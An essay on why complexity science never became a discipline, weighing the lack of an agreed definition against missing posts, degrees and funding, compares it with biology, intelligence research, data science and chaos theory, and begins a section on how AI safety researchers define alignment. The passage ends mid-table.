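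The figure should be treated with some care because Li Vigni found most of his interviewees through particular institutions, especially the Santa Fe Institute and the Complex Systems Institute in Paris. The interviews he quotes also date from 2015 to 2018, about 20 years after the original project ended, so they can't show how many people had once believed in it or whether the missing definition changed their minds.

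Li Vigni's interviews do show how people in the field see it now. Interviewees called complexity a frame of mind, an approach, or a "comfortable umbrella for interdisciplinarity". A French geographer did not feel more like a complexity scientist than a geographer, and Li Vigni says practically everyone he interviewed felt the same way about their own discipline. When he asked doctoral students and young researchers at the institutes why they had come, none mentioned the study of complexity itself. They had come for a technique, an established specialty or a particular researcher.

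Li Vigni calls this arrangement a "scientific platform", a meeting place where specialties from several disciplines share tools and a label without merging. The term evokes both a railway platform, where people get on and off, and the set of components that a carmaker uses in several models. Many members belong to specialties that are marginal within their own disciplines. Quantitative geographers, for example, have to defend their models against qualitative geographers who consider such models reductionist or useless. At a complexity institute they meet allies who use similar methods, which strengthens their position in that dispute.

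Members of a platform can also share costs. The Paris institute, for example, developed software that lets modellers from many French universities test their models on large computing grids. Members can also choose when to emphasise the complexity label. They usually list it second, third or fourth in their CVs, if at all, but put it first when it is likely to attract money.

Li Vigni considered and rejected other names for the field, including "interdiscipline." The sociologist Scott Frickel had used that term for genetic toxicology, a hybrid field with deliberately porous boundaries that solves practical problems. Complexity scientists come from many more fields and set out to do theory. They also have few conflicts with one another, because biologists and social scientists who join already know the numerical tools or want to learn them, and members who are marginal in their own disciplines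 need allies. Li Vigni guesses that cognitive science and his own field, the social study of science and technology, are platforms too, but he has not done the fieldwork to test this. The platform concept describes well what complexity science became, but it doesn't explain why the founders failed to get the discipline they wanted.

### The case for blaming the definition

In his 1995 article, Horgan wrote that the problems of complexity "begin with the term itself". Researchers had repeatedly debated whether to drop the word because it had become so meaningless, but they always kept it for its public-relations value. They often said "interesting" when they meant "complex". Horgan asked which government agency would pay for a "unified theory of interesting things".

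The Santa Fe Institute was due to receive about half of its $5 million budget for 1995 from the federal government. If the word "complexity" brought in money that a plainer word would not have, its vagueness helped the field grow even as it damaged the field's reputation.

The management scholar Steven Phelan made a different argument, that a field without a definition cannot keep out pseudo-science. This would be a serious weakness, since disciplines exist partly to control who does their kind of work. There is some evidence for Phelan's argument: a project officer at the European Commission told Li Vigni that the field had at times looked "sexy" enough to attract applicants who only pretended to have ideas from complex systems science. But the officer could evidently recognize these applicants without an agreed definition.

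A definition of complexity may also be the wrong way to protect the field from bad work. Precise claims provide that protection, and researchers can make them about ants or networks without settling what the whole field is about. Nobody had defined complexity when Mitchell and her colleagues refuted one version of the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, and only the vagueness of the looser version kept them from testing it too.

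Without a definition, it might also be hard to agree on what students should learn. The existing degrees fit this explanation, since each covers only a few specialties. But the Santa Fe Institute's summer schools have taught a fairly standard set of tools since 1988. Holme (2024), in *Surviving the complexity winter*, thinks that the typical syllabus, including its storyline and skills, was already complete in *Synergetics*, a 1981 book by the physicist Hermann Haken. When Holme taught complex systems for the first time in ten years, he ignored that syllabus and taught a "zoo of ideas and frameworks" instead, though he admits that his course still lacks a good narrative. So a standard course was possible without a definition, although not everyone wants to teach it.

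Some researchers leave the word "complexity" out of their grant applications, but the two explanations given for this have little to do with the missing definition. A biophysicist in Cologne told Li Vigni about a discussion of whether to put the word in a project's title. Everyone said no, because the term was "too oversold". The project officer in Brussels said instead that scientists who bring supposedly revolutionary tools into someone else's specialty are afraid of offending the specialists there. People avoided the word because others had promised too much in its name, and might have avoided it even if everyone had agreed on its meaning.

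Horgan (2024) gave the definition even less weight when he restated his case in *The Chaoplexity Delusion*. "Chaoplexity" is his name for chaos and complexity together. He was replying to the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who had agreed that scientists still lack a proper definition of complexity but hoped that new mathematics would lead to a law explaining when complexity arises. Horgan mentions the "more than 30" definitions in a parenthesis. His main complaints are that the field has discovered no new fundamental laws and that its enthusiasts mistook some useful tools for a key to everything. He thinks enthusiasts for cybernetics made the same mistake earlier.

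That is a fair test of what the founders promised, but not of whether complexity science is a discipline, because a field can train and employ people without discovering fundamental laws. Together, the two articles make a stronger case against the promised general theory than against the missing definition.

### Did Horgan's article end the search for a general theory?

According to Li Vigni, the Santa Fe Institute's trustees and scientific advisers officially gave up the general theory in 1995 because of Horgan's article, and pushed some people out. Researchers turned to more limited theories that still crossed disciplines, on subjects such as robustness, contagion and ageing. If Li Vigni is right, Horgan's article, which began its critique with the definition of complexity, helped end the attempt to unify the field.

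The article did have an effect. Dillon confirms that the institute had a run of bad press in the mid-1990s, and that its next president, the microbiologist Ellen Goldberg, made this one of her first concerns. Li Vigni, who studied the institute's archives, describes how its leaders began to stress cooperation with experimenters. In its 1996 call for postdoctoral researchers, the institute promised special consideration to applicants whose projects included experiments or data collection elsewhere.

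But some of the change had started earlier. Horgan himself reported that Mitchell had disowned the idea of a unified theory. He also quoted Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the institute and sat on its board, complaining of "tremendous hype".

The official decision is also less well documented than its aftermath. Li Vigni cites the institute's publications from 1997 onwards for the new research topics, but no document from 1995 for the decision itself. Dillon describes Goldberg's response as a renewed commitment to rigorous science and more effort to make sure that visiting journalists understood the institute's mission. An institute could do both and still look for a general theory. Horgan's article most likely hastened a gradual retreat that had already begun. Li Vigni himself notes that the institute's bulletin began to call complexity a "way of thinking" more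 often than a discipline only at the end of the 1990s.

The institute's leaders did not treat the missing definition as the problem. Goldberg blamed "hand-waving", the habit of answering questions about research details with vague statements, and, Dillon reports, saw no fundamental weakness in the institute's conception of complexity. Horgan's most damaging quotation came from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who called artificial life, the attempt to imitate living things on computers, "basically a fact-free science". More experiments and data were a sensible response to that criticism, which a definition would not have answered.

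### Posts, money and home disciplines

Dillon writes that the founders deliberately left the term vague so that a wide range of subjects would fit. He took most of his early history from a 1992 book by the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, but Li Vigni reached a similar conclusion from archives and interviews. Li Vigni calls the vagueness one of the "glues" that hold the group together. A term that can refer to a cell, a social network or a financial market gives researchers from very different fields a reason to meet, and it is most useful when they are raising money or addressing the public.

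Holme and Liljeros (2015), in *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science*, call complexity science "in many ways a social movement" of researchers on marginalised topics, many of which could just as well have been independent fields. They note that it has no accepted definition, but they don't think its diversity has necessarily been a problem. It encouraged scientists from different backgrounds, including the two of them, to try working together.

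By deliberately leaving "complexity" undefined, the founders may have attracted members but prevented the field from becoming a discipline. But they also lacked much else that a discipline needs, starting with money.

Li Vigni found a 1984 archival document that sets a fundraising target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorial chairs, $60 million for hiring a hundred scientists, and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. The founders wanted a research centre, a university and a think tank in one. The institute's budget was about $100,000 in its first year, had passed $1 million by 1988, and levelled off at around $12 million in the early 2000s. The town barred both student dormitories and laboratories at the institute's present site.

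So the best-known centre in the field had no professorships and, as Dillon confirms, awarded no degrees. It taught postdoctoral researchers, students from other universities and summer school participants, then sent them back. Others copied the model because it was cheap. A complexity institute needs little more than offices, computers and a few permanent staff, which helps explain why sixty of them appeared and why they created so few careers.

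Li Vigni argues in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that the institute took its form partly because it lacked money, but also because its founders conceived it as an agile organisation in a competitive environment. In 2001 its members were still debating whether to offer tenure. Supporters told Dillon that more stability would make collaborations last longer. Opponents thought that the constant stream of visitors made the institute productive, and feared that tenure would make it rigid.

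Researchers therefore still made their careers in their home disciplines and faced pressure to conform to them. James Crutchfield, who helped to invent statistical complexity, was a physicist at Berkeley when senior colleagues told him that he was "a little too broad". He built electronic circuits, ran simulations and proved theorems, and they wanted him to choose between experiment and theory. They didn't object that he had failed to define complexity. He first divided his time between Berkeley and the Santa Fe Institute, and later moved to the institute full-time. Most people couldn't follow him, because the institute had only about 15 full-time scientists in 2001. A computer scientist in Paris told Li Vigni that complexity was a place to "have fun", but that people who wanted promotion had to stay within their discipline.

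The disciplines also took over some of the field's best ideas. Holme reports a conversation with a management scholar who said that ideas such as the edge of chaos had become so well integrated into the management literature that nobody there looked to complexity science for new ones. The edge of chaos is a slightly awkward example, since it did badly when Mitchell and her colleagues tested it, and an idea can evidently enter textbooks without being well supported. One conversation is also weak evidence for a general trend, but it is consistent with the history of computational epidemiology, whose founders won a place in public health and no longer needed a separate discipline.

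Li Vigni compares complex systems to nanotechnology and the "internet of things", labels that research funders favour for some years and then drop. The best period for complexity in Europe was from 2004 to 2015, when the European Commission supported it with more than €100 million, according to an e-mail from one of the mathematicians who evaluated the projects. That is roughly €9 million a year for the whole continent, not far from the annual budget of the Santa Fe Institute alone. The money also went to temporary projects, so it couldn't provide the continuing salaries that a department needs.

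### Which facts separate the explanations?

All of these explanations are compatible with the outcome. They differ in what else one should expect to find.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed definition | Employers and funders object to the vagueness, and leaders respond by trying to settle it | Horgan objected, but the institute responded with experiments and data |
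| No degrees or permanent posts | The field attracts many people but trains few successors | Sixty institutes, very few PhD programmes |
| Careers in home disciplines | Members publish and seek promotion at home | They do, though perhaps because they have no alternative |
| Absorption of ideas | Ideas spread while the label fades | Some cases fit, but much of the evidence is anecdotal |
| Changing fashions | Activity rises and falls with project money | Partly true, but the institutes were multiplying before 2004 |

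The missing definition is a poor explanation for the field's ups and downs. Complexity had no agreed definition in 1984, 2005 or 2021, so the lack of one can't explain why the number of institutes tripled between 2001 and 2010. Li Vigni thinks the likely reason is the success of network theory. But the lack of a definition could still have kept the field from becoming a discipline throughout that time.

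The physicists in Dresden and Paris who treat complexity as a topic within physics have no better definition of it than anyone in Santa Fe, but they can make careers of studying complex systems because physics already provides the degrees, journals and jobs. The missing definition evidently does not prevent such careers, but the Santa Fe researchers lacked a system of training and employment of their own.

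Even a good definition of complexity would not persuade a physics department that a young researcher's work contains enough physics. It might even weaken the researcher's case by making it clearer that the work belongs to another field.

The best argument that the missing definition mattered is that it may have made fundraising harder. Li Vigni remarks that the founders were never likely to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for an undertaking that was "still-undefined". If donors hesitated for this reason, the lack of chairs and degrees was partly a result of the lack of a clear subject. This seems plausible, but the founders' more basic problem in 1984 was that they had not yet agreed to study complexity. Donors might have funded a university of complex systems without a formal definition, but they were unlikely to fund one whose founders were still discussing its subject.

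Researchers also kept their old affiliations because complexity science offered few jobs, and universities had little reason to create jobs for people who already had departments. An agreed definition alone would not have broken this circle. Forty professorships might have, because professors of a subject can train students and grant degrees in it even if they disagree about what the subject is. A successful general theory might also have broken it by giving universities something to teach that no existing department could offer.

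On this evidence, the missing definition played a small part. It made the field easier to criticize and may have discouraged donors. The lack of posts and degrees explains more, as does the failure of the general theory that was supposed to justify them. This conclusion would be weaker if a university were found to have turned down a department of complexity science because nobody could define the subject.

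### The 2021 Nobel Prize and the "complexity winter"

The study of complex systems can be widely accepted without being a discipline. In awarding the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics to Parisi, Manabe and Hasselmann for work on "complex physical systems", the prize committee clearly endorsed the study of such systems as respectable science.

The prize is much weaker evidence about complexity science as a field. The laureates did most of this work between the 1960s and about 1980, before the Santa Fe Institute existed, working as physicists and climate scientists. Complexity scientists have some claim to the credit, because Li Vigni lists spin glasses, the disordered magnets that Parisi studied, among the dozen or so methods they commonly use. But the committee could recognise Parisi's work without deciding what complexity is, and physics departments could employ people to continue it. The prize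 is good evidence that research on complex systems can win acceptance without a definition or a discipline, but it can't show whether the field would have done better with them.

A field that has not become a discipline may also find it harder to keep credit for its successes. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks. Holme thought complexity scientists should celebrate as they had in 2021, because the movements their field grew out of had long been interested in the biological basis of computation, but his colleagues unanimously called it a prize for AI.

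Holme describes the present as a "complexity winter". He points to the absorption of the field's ideas into other disciplines and its fading presence in politics. Governments once appointed advisers on systems science and founded institutes for it, and even the Vatican held conferences on complexity, but he sees little of this now. He compares this to the "AI winters", when interest in artificial intelligence collapsed before recovering. He expects complexity science to recover too, because people want to understand how things fit together, not only predict them. That desire is a reason to think the questions will last, but other disciplines could also take them up.

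Holme is more worried about what complexity scientists themselves now count as complexity science. Recent conferences on complex systems have included many studies of large language models, which he considers "cool science, but hardly complexity science". He fears the field could die by presenting itself as something popular that it isn't. This resembles Phelan's worry about pseudo-science, except that the work Holme would exclude is good. A definition would give conference organisers a reason to reject these studies, but only if they wanted one, and many may prefer the larger audience.

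## Do established disciplines have settled definitions?

Several fields, including biology, have become disciplines without an agreed definition, as we would expect if the lack of one did little to stop complexity science from becoming a discipline. Some fields with exact definitions never became disciplines.

### What the members of a mature field share

Four well-known accounts of science describe what holds a mature field together, and none of them requires an agreed definition of its subject.

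Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the members of a mature field share a paradigm. He used the word in several senses, of which the most relevant here is a past achievement that researchers take as a model for their own work. Physics students, for example, learn mechanics by solving standard problems about pendulums and planets, then treat new problems as variations on these. Lugg quotes Kuhn's remark that research problems may relate to one another "by resemblance and by modeling" rather than by explicit rules. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn adds that a paradigm also gives a community a criterion for choosing problems it can assume have solutions.

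In a passage quoted in *normal science and rules*, Kuhn says that researchers can do without rules only while they accept the existing solutions without question. They argue about rules before they have a paradigm, and again when they start to doubt it. On this view, long arguments over definitions are a symptom of a field's troubles rather than their cause, and some people make a similar diagnosis of research on AI alignment. Kindi objects in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that the contrast between paradigms and rules is misleading, because paradigms set rules. But rules for doing research are different from a definition of what the research is about.

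The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided science into research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other hypotheses that they are willing to change. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. A hard core consists of claims about the world, and people can hold such claims without good definitions. Newton defined mass as density times volume, and the physicist Ernst Mach objected in the 1880s that this was circular, since density is mass per unit volume. By then physicists had been using Newton's laws successfully for nearly two centuries.

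Stephen Toulmin, another philosopher, gave more importance to shared goals. In *Human Understanding* (1972), he called a discipline "compact" if its members agree on what they are trying to achieve and have professional forums for judging new ideas by common standards. Diffuse disciplines meet these conditions only loosely. In "would-be" disciplines, people hope to meet them but still disagree about basic aims and methods, as Toulmin thought many behavioural scientists did. Of the four accounts, his raises the most difficulty for complexity science, because people who can't say what they are trying to explain will have trouble judging whether anyone has explained it. Even so, a group can agree on a goal, such as predicting epidemics, without defining its subject.

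In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), Richard Whitley compared fields on two scales rather than setting a single standard. Task uncertainty is high if results are unpredictable and researchers disagree about what the results mean or which problems matter. Mutual dependence is high if researchers need each other's results and approval to build a reputation. Physics has low task uncertainty and high mutual dependence. Management research is near the opposite end of both scales, but business schools employ a great many management researchers. Whitley called disciplines units of labour market control, and on his account a field can remain disunited for decades and still train and employ its own members.

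### A loose concept in immunology

The historian Ilana Löwy (1992), in *The Strength of Loose Concepts*, went further and argued that vague concepts, which she called boundary concepts, had helped immunology grow. Groups with different aims, such as laboratory biologists and doctors, can each adapt such a concept to their own work and still use it to cooperate. Li Vigni views the word "complexity" similarly, although immunologists, unlike complexity researchers, ended up with a discipline.

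The best-known loose concept in immunology is the "self". In the 1940s and 1950s, Frank Macfarlane Burnet and other immunologists came to see their subject as the study of how an organism distinguishes itself from everything else. Sankaran (2012), in *The pluripotent history of immunology*, explains that this let them study infections, allergies and organ transplants, which seem to have little in common, within a single system.

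Immunologists have not settled what the self is, or whether they need the idea. In 1994 Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to signs of damage more than to foreignness. Thomas Pradeu and Edgardo Carosella pointed out that some immune cells consume the body's own dead cells, which are not foreign. The philosopher Alfred Tauber thinks the concept of self has led immunologists to ignore a large body of data. Transplant doctors still find the concept useful, however. As *Self or nonself* points out, they have to stop the patient's body from reacting to foreign tissue, whichever theory best explains that reaction.

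The concept of the self can explain only part of immunology's development, because the field is older than the concept. Sankaran mentions textbooks with "immunology" in their titles from 1927 and 1946, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* dates the theory based on the self to after the Second World War. The usual modern definition of immunology, "the study of the immune system", is also younger than the field, since the phrase "immune system" came into use only in the late 1960s. Burnet's idea may well have helped immunology to expand, as Löwy's argument implies, but doctors had been using vaccines and antitoxins for decades by then, so the field had practical uses before it had even a vague central concept.

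### More than a hundred definitions of life

Biology, the study of life, is clearly an established discipline, yet it has no agreed definition of life. The biophysicist Edward Trifonov writes in *What Is Life?* that the literature contains more than 100 definitions, none of them broadly accepted. He analysed the vocabulary of 123 definitions, sorted the main terms into nine groups, and combined two of these to define life as self-reproduction with variations. Taken literally, this definition excludes mules, which are alive but almost always sterile.

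*On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) has a longer list of definitions of life, with 135 entries. The first 95 come from one earlier collection and the next 33 from another, and the last seven are more recent. The total exaggerates the number of rival positions. The physiologist Claude Bernard has two entries for 1878, and another entry comes from a dictionary. In the first entry, from 1855, Rudolf Virchow hardly defines life, but predicts that it will always remain something apart.

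Current researchers also disagree. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked experts from several disciplines to define life in about three sentences at most, and received 68 answers. Three language models rated how closely each pair agreed, from −1 to 1, and the averaged ratings showed a continuous spread of views rather than clearly separate camps. The team picked the experts by hand, and 41 of the 68 worked in the United States, so the result can't show how common each view is.

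In an informal survey reported in *The problem of defining life* (2026), Abbott and Persson asked 40 professional biologists at Lund University whether viruses are alive, and the answers split almost exactly in half. Most introductory textbooks state categorically that viruses are not alive. Few biologists need to settle the matter, because virologists can study how a virus infects a cell whether or not they consider viruses alive.

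The philosopher Edouard Machery (2011) argues in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* that defining life is either impossible or pointless. Any definition must be of either the everyday concept or a scientific one. He thinks attempts to define the everyday concept will fail, because ordinary people don't decide what is alive by checking a list of conditions, and no such list would capture their judgements without being arbitrary.

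A scientific definition of life may be possible, but Machery expects each discipline to arrive at a different one. Researchers on the origin of life want a definition that covers the simplest possible organisms. Researchers trying to create life in computers should want a stricter one, because a program that met an easy standard would not impress critics. Synthetic biologists can watch whether a chemical system evolves in the laboratory, but a space probe doesn't stay on a planet long enough for that. There would then be several definitions and no way to decide which revealed what life really is.

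One could combine the definitions, but Machery rejects both ways of doing so. If an entity has to satisfy every definition, only the obvious cases might remain, and those didn't need a definition. If it has to satisfy at least one, that is just another definition to choose from.

Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, reply that a definition can be worth having even if it isn't the only one. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, defends the same position with the example of astronomers who look for life on planets around other stars. They can measure little except light, so they work with a definition based on gases that carbon-based organisms would probably produce. This definition would be useless to a doctor, but it helps astronomers decide what to look for.

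Alba Amilburu, Álvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo object that such working definitions can neither separate life from non-life nor unify biology, and so can't explain how biology advances. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have explained a great deal about living things without a unified theory. He also cites scientists who did without a definition. The ecologist Rob Hengeveld never felt the need for one when he studied ground beetles. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who works on the origin of life, has not seen attempts to define life help anyone understand how chemistry became biology.

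Machery and his critics both expect several definitions and disagree mainly about whether these are worth the effort. Neither side treats the lack of a single definition as a threat to biology. Machery expects disagreements within a discipline to fade as it progresses, because its members study the same phenomena with the same theoretical tools. He doesn't expect this of disagreements between disciplines, which is less reassuring for a field like complexity science.

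### Seventy-one definitions of intelligence

"Intelligence" has a similar history in psychology and in AI. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from organisations and reference works, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The AI researchers' definitions include Legg and Hutter's own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

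Like Holme on complex systems, Legg and Hutter think many of the definitions mean the same thing in different words. But the psychologists and AI researchers seem further apart than this suggests. Half of the AI researchers' definitions contain the word "goal", compared with only two of the psychologists' 35. The psychologists more often mention learning, judgement or adaptation. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition implies the ability to learn and adapt, since an agent without it would not succeed in many environments. That is plausible, but it makes learning a means to intelligence, whereas one psychologist on the list defines intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience.

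They also turned their definition into a formula. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, the agent's "universal intelligence" is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers all environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so success in a simple environment counts for more than success in a complicated one. Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. The formula also did not settle the definition of intelligence, since *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) presents a different one and treats Legg and Hutter's as one aspect of it.

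Psychologists used tests as a practical substitute for a definition of intelligence. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test to identify French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and other psychologists soon adapted it. Edwin Boring even wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. That is an unsatisfying definition, but it described what psychologists were doing, and schools and armies wanted the test results. Complexity scientists never had a measure that outsiders asked for in this way.

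Intelligence is an imperfect test of whether disciplines need definitions, because it is only one of many topics in psychology. A psychologist who studies vision can ignore the dispute over how to define intelligence. AI is a closer parallel to complexity science, since its name contains the disputed word. It has its own conferences, journals and jobs, and governments and companies consult its experts. But it developed largely within computer science departments, so it could rely on another discipline for many of its degrees and posts.

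### Data science

Data science is a more recent case than biology or psychology. The University of Virginia opened a School of Data Science in 2019, many other universities award degrees in the subject, and employers advertise for data scientists. But Porcu, El Moukari and colleagues (2025), in *Data Science*, find that "a feeling of overwhelming confusion prevails" about how to define it. People disagree about whether data science is statistics. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has argued that data science isn't a single discipline, because it takes too wide a range of skills.

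Porcu and colleagues think it is one, and they propose new definitions. They define a data scientist as an organised group of "data agents", each of which may be a human or a machine. Few companies that hire data scientists would recognise the job from this description, but they can evidently hire them without it.

Data science has most of the signs of a discipline, including the posts and degrees that complexity science lacked. According to Porcu and colleagues, the statistician David Donoho thinks commercial rather than intellectual developments drove the idea of data science as a combination of statistics and computing. If he is right, universities had a reason to open programmes before anyone had settled what they should contain. Universities could still divide data science between statistics and computer science, so it is too early to say whether it will last as a separate discipline.

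### Fields with exact definitions

Reliability engineering has had a precise definition for almost as long as it has existed. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability is a new science*, recount, it comes from a 1957 report by an advisory group of the US Department of Defense. The group defined reliability as the probability that a system will do its job for a given length of time, in given conditions, without failing. Engineers can calculate with this. If a system needs all of its n parts to work, and the parts fail independently, its reliability R is the product of theirs:

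R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If a device needs all of its 100 parts to work and each is 99% reliable, the device works only about 37% of the time. The definition also let the department write reliability requirements into its purchasing contracts. Military standards and handbooks followed, and Li and colleagues say that this established reliability engineering as an independent discipline.

The definition of reliability did not settle what kind of field reliability was. In 2017 a conference in Grenoble held a panel called "Is Reliability a New Science?", and contributors to a later special issue disagreed on the answer. One concluded that reliability can meet common criteria for a science, another placed it closer to engineering, and a third thought its importance to society mattered more than the label. Complexity scientists, who have no agreed definition of complexity, have had much the same argument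 about their own field.

Chaos theory has exact definitions but did not become a discipline. In a standard definition from the 1980s, the mathematician Robert Devaney called a system chaotic if it meets three conditions. First, some trajectory leads from any region, however small, to any other. Second, points that eventually return to where they started lie arbitrarily close to every point. Third, tiny differences between starting points grow large. One version of the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), meets all three. Starting values of 0.3 and 0.3001 lead to about 0.55 and 0.15 after 12 steps.

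In 1992 five mathematicians proved that Devaney's third condition follows from the other two, making it redundant. Nobody could prove anything comparable about the usual lists of features of complex systems. Mathematicians also use other definitions of chaos, but each is exact enough for them to work out how it relates to the rest. Researchers on chaos founded journals and attracted much public attention, but most remained mathematicians, physicists, meteorologists or ecologists, because chaotic behaviour occurs in all their subjects and their departments already employed people to study it.

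Catastrophe theory did worse. The French mathematician René Thom studied systems in which a smooth change in conditions causes a sudden jump, and showed that if at most four conditions vary, the typical jumps take only seven basic forms. The best known is the cusp, in which a system with state x and conditions a and b settles at low points of

V(x) = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx

Suppose a is −3 and b rises slowly from 0. The system can start at a low point where x is about 1.73, and x then falls smoothly to 1 as b approaches 2. Beyond 2, this low point disappears and x drops suddenly to about −2. If b falls again, the system doesn't jump back until b reaches −2.

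In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman and others applied René Thom's catastrophe theory to stock-market crashes, prison riots and dogs that suddenly attack or flee. In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that many of these applications rested on weak assumptions and had achieved little. Thom's mathematics was sound, but its exact definition of a catastrophe didn't help researchers decide which real events were catastrophes in that sense. For example, one can't tell from his theorem whether a dog's anger behaves like a variable in the model. Interest in the applications soon faded, although mathematicians kept working on the theory.

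### What a table of cases can show

These fields fill all four cells of a simple table. The classification is approximate, particularly for data science and AI.

| | Became a discipline | Did not become a discipline |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact definition of its central object** | Reliability engineering | Chaos theory, catastrophe theory |
| **No agreed definition** | Biology, immunology, data science, AI (partly) | Complexity science, phrenology |

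Biologists have no agreed definition of life, so not every discipline has an agreed definition of its subject. If an agreed definition were part of what "discipline" means, biology would not be a discipline. Chaos theory is a counterexample to the claim that an exact definition guarantees a discipline.

The table can't show whether a definition makes a field more likely to succeed. That would require comparing how often fields with and without definitions became disciplines, using something close to a complete list of the fields people have tried to found. Most of the fields in the table are there because they are famous or because someone has written about their definitions, and undefined fields that failed quickly are especially likely to be missing. If a hundred of those had failed for every one that succeeded without a definition, as data science did, a definition could be very valuable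 and the table would look the same.

The terms in the two columns also differ in scope. "Life" covers everything that biologists study, while chaos is one of many types of behaviour that mathematicians study. A narrow subject is easier to define and perhaps less likely to need its own department. This may explain both why chaos theory had an exact definition and why it did not become a separate discipline.

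### What biologists had instead

Even if the classification is right, biology may be a misleading model for a new field. Biologists have always had plenty of organisms that everyone agreed were alive and experiments that others could repeat, and medical schools needed their knowledge. Aristotle tried to say what distinguishes living things long before modern biology, but biologists could leave the question open because so little of their work depended on the answer.

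The history of genetics supports this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gene* states that geneticists never had one generally accepted definition of the gene. When Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909, he wanted it to be free of any hypothesis about what genes were made of or where they were. In the lecture for his 1933 Nobel Prize, Thomas Hunt Morgan said that it made no difference to genetic experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

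Geneticists could work without an agreed definition of the gene because they agreed about so much else. In 1900 three botanists reported that their breeding experiments, on plants such as maize and peas, confirmed the patterns of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had published decades earlier. From the early 1910s, Morgan's group bred fruit flies and recorded how often two traits that a fly had inherited together became separated in its offspring. They assumed that genes lay in a line along each chromosome, and that genes further apart became separated more often. If genes A and B separate in 5% of offspring, and B and C in 3%, then A and C should separate in roughly 8% if B lies between them, or 2% if C lies between A and B. Other researchers could check such predictions by breeding enough flies, so they could agree on a gene's position on the map even if they disagreed about what a gene was.

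This is what Kuhn meant by a paradigm, and it suggests that a field lacking both a definition and such shared results can't assume it will succeed as biology has. Machery's survey of the fields in which people try to define life supports the same conclusion. Evolutionary and molecular biologists have proposed definitions, but the need seems most pressing in younger fields such as artificial life and the search for life on other planets. Researchers there face doubtful cases and hope a definition will help them decide what to build or look for. Complexity scientists are in a similar position, because magnets, hurricanes and companies are doubtful cases for at least some of them.

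Data science partly answers the objection, since it is new and has no equivalent of the fruit fly, but it does have a substitute. Porcu and colleagues describe Donoho's view that prediction methods owe much of their success to the "common task framework", in which teams receive the same data, try to predict the same outcomes, and are scored by the same rule on data they haven't seen. People who disagree about whether data science is statistics can still see which team's predictions scored best.

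Complexity scientists share models, such as the sandpile and the Ising model, but they don't agree on how far results from these models apply. Geneticists faced the same question when they moved from flies to other organisms, and Barbara McClintock could investigate it in maize by looking for rearranged chromosomes under a microscope. When physicists tested the sandpile model on rice, the outcome depended on the shape of the grains.

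## How do AI safety researchers define alignment?

AI safety researchers study how to prevent harm from AI systems, and many call their central goal "alignment". An aligned system is roughly one that has the goals or behaviour it should have. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) write in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on very advanced future systems, and that people in other parts of AI then took it up with other meanings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that the literature contains many definitions, not all of them compatible.

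### What the operator wants

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, gives a well-known narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. Suppose an AI goes out to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the AI aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Knowing more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

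He kept the definition narrow so that it would name only the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing. He saw working out what the right thing is as a separate problem, less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

Christiano also calls his definition "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. An AI may not be trying to achieve what its training rewarded, just as people often try to do things other than reproduce, even though evolution selected them for reproduction. He finds "what the operator wants" even harder to define, and regards clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. He expects a more precise concept to emerge, though perhaps only after significant progress, much as Mitchell expects research on complex systems to produce better terms.

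The definition also leaves out why the AI is trying. An AI that shares its operator's values and one that cooperates only because it gets something in return would both count as aligned, although the second could stop cooperating when it no longer benefited.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same idea. But he used a different definition when writing about research funding. His undated note *AI alignment topics* defines AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". An AI with excellent motives that kept making disastrous mistakes would fail by that standard.

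### From instructions to values

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared several well-known statements of the problem. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote of what people "really desire", while later writers referred to human values or to the user's intentions. These sound alike, but Gabriel argues that they are significantly different goals. He distinguishes six and finds a difficulty with each:

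| Target | What the AI does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
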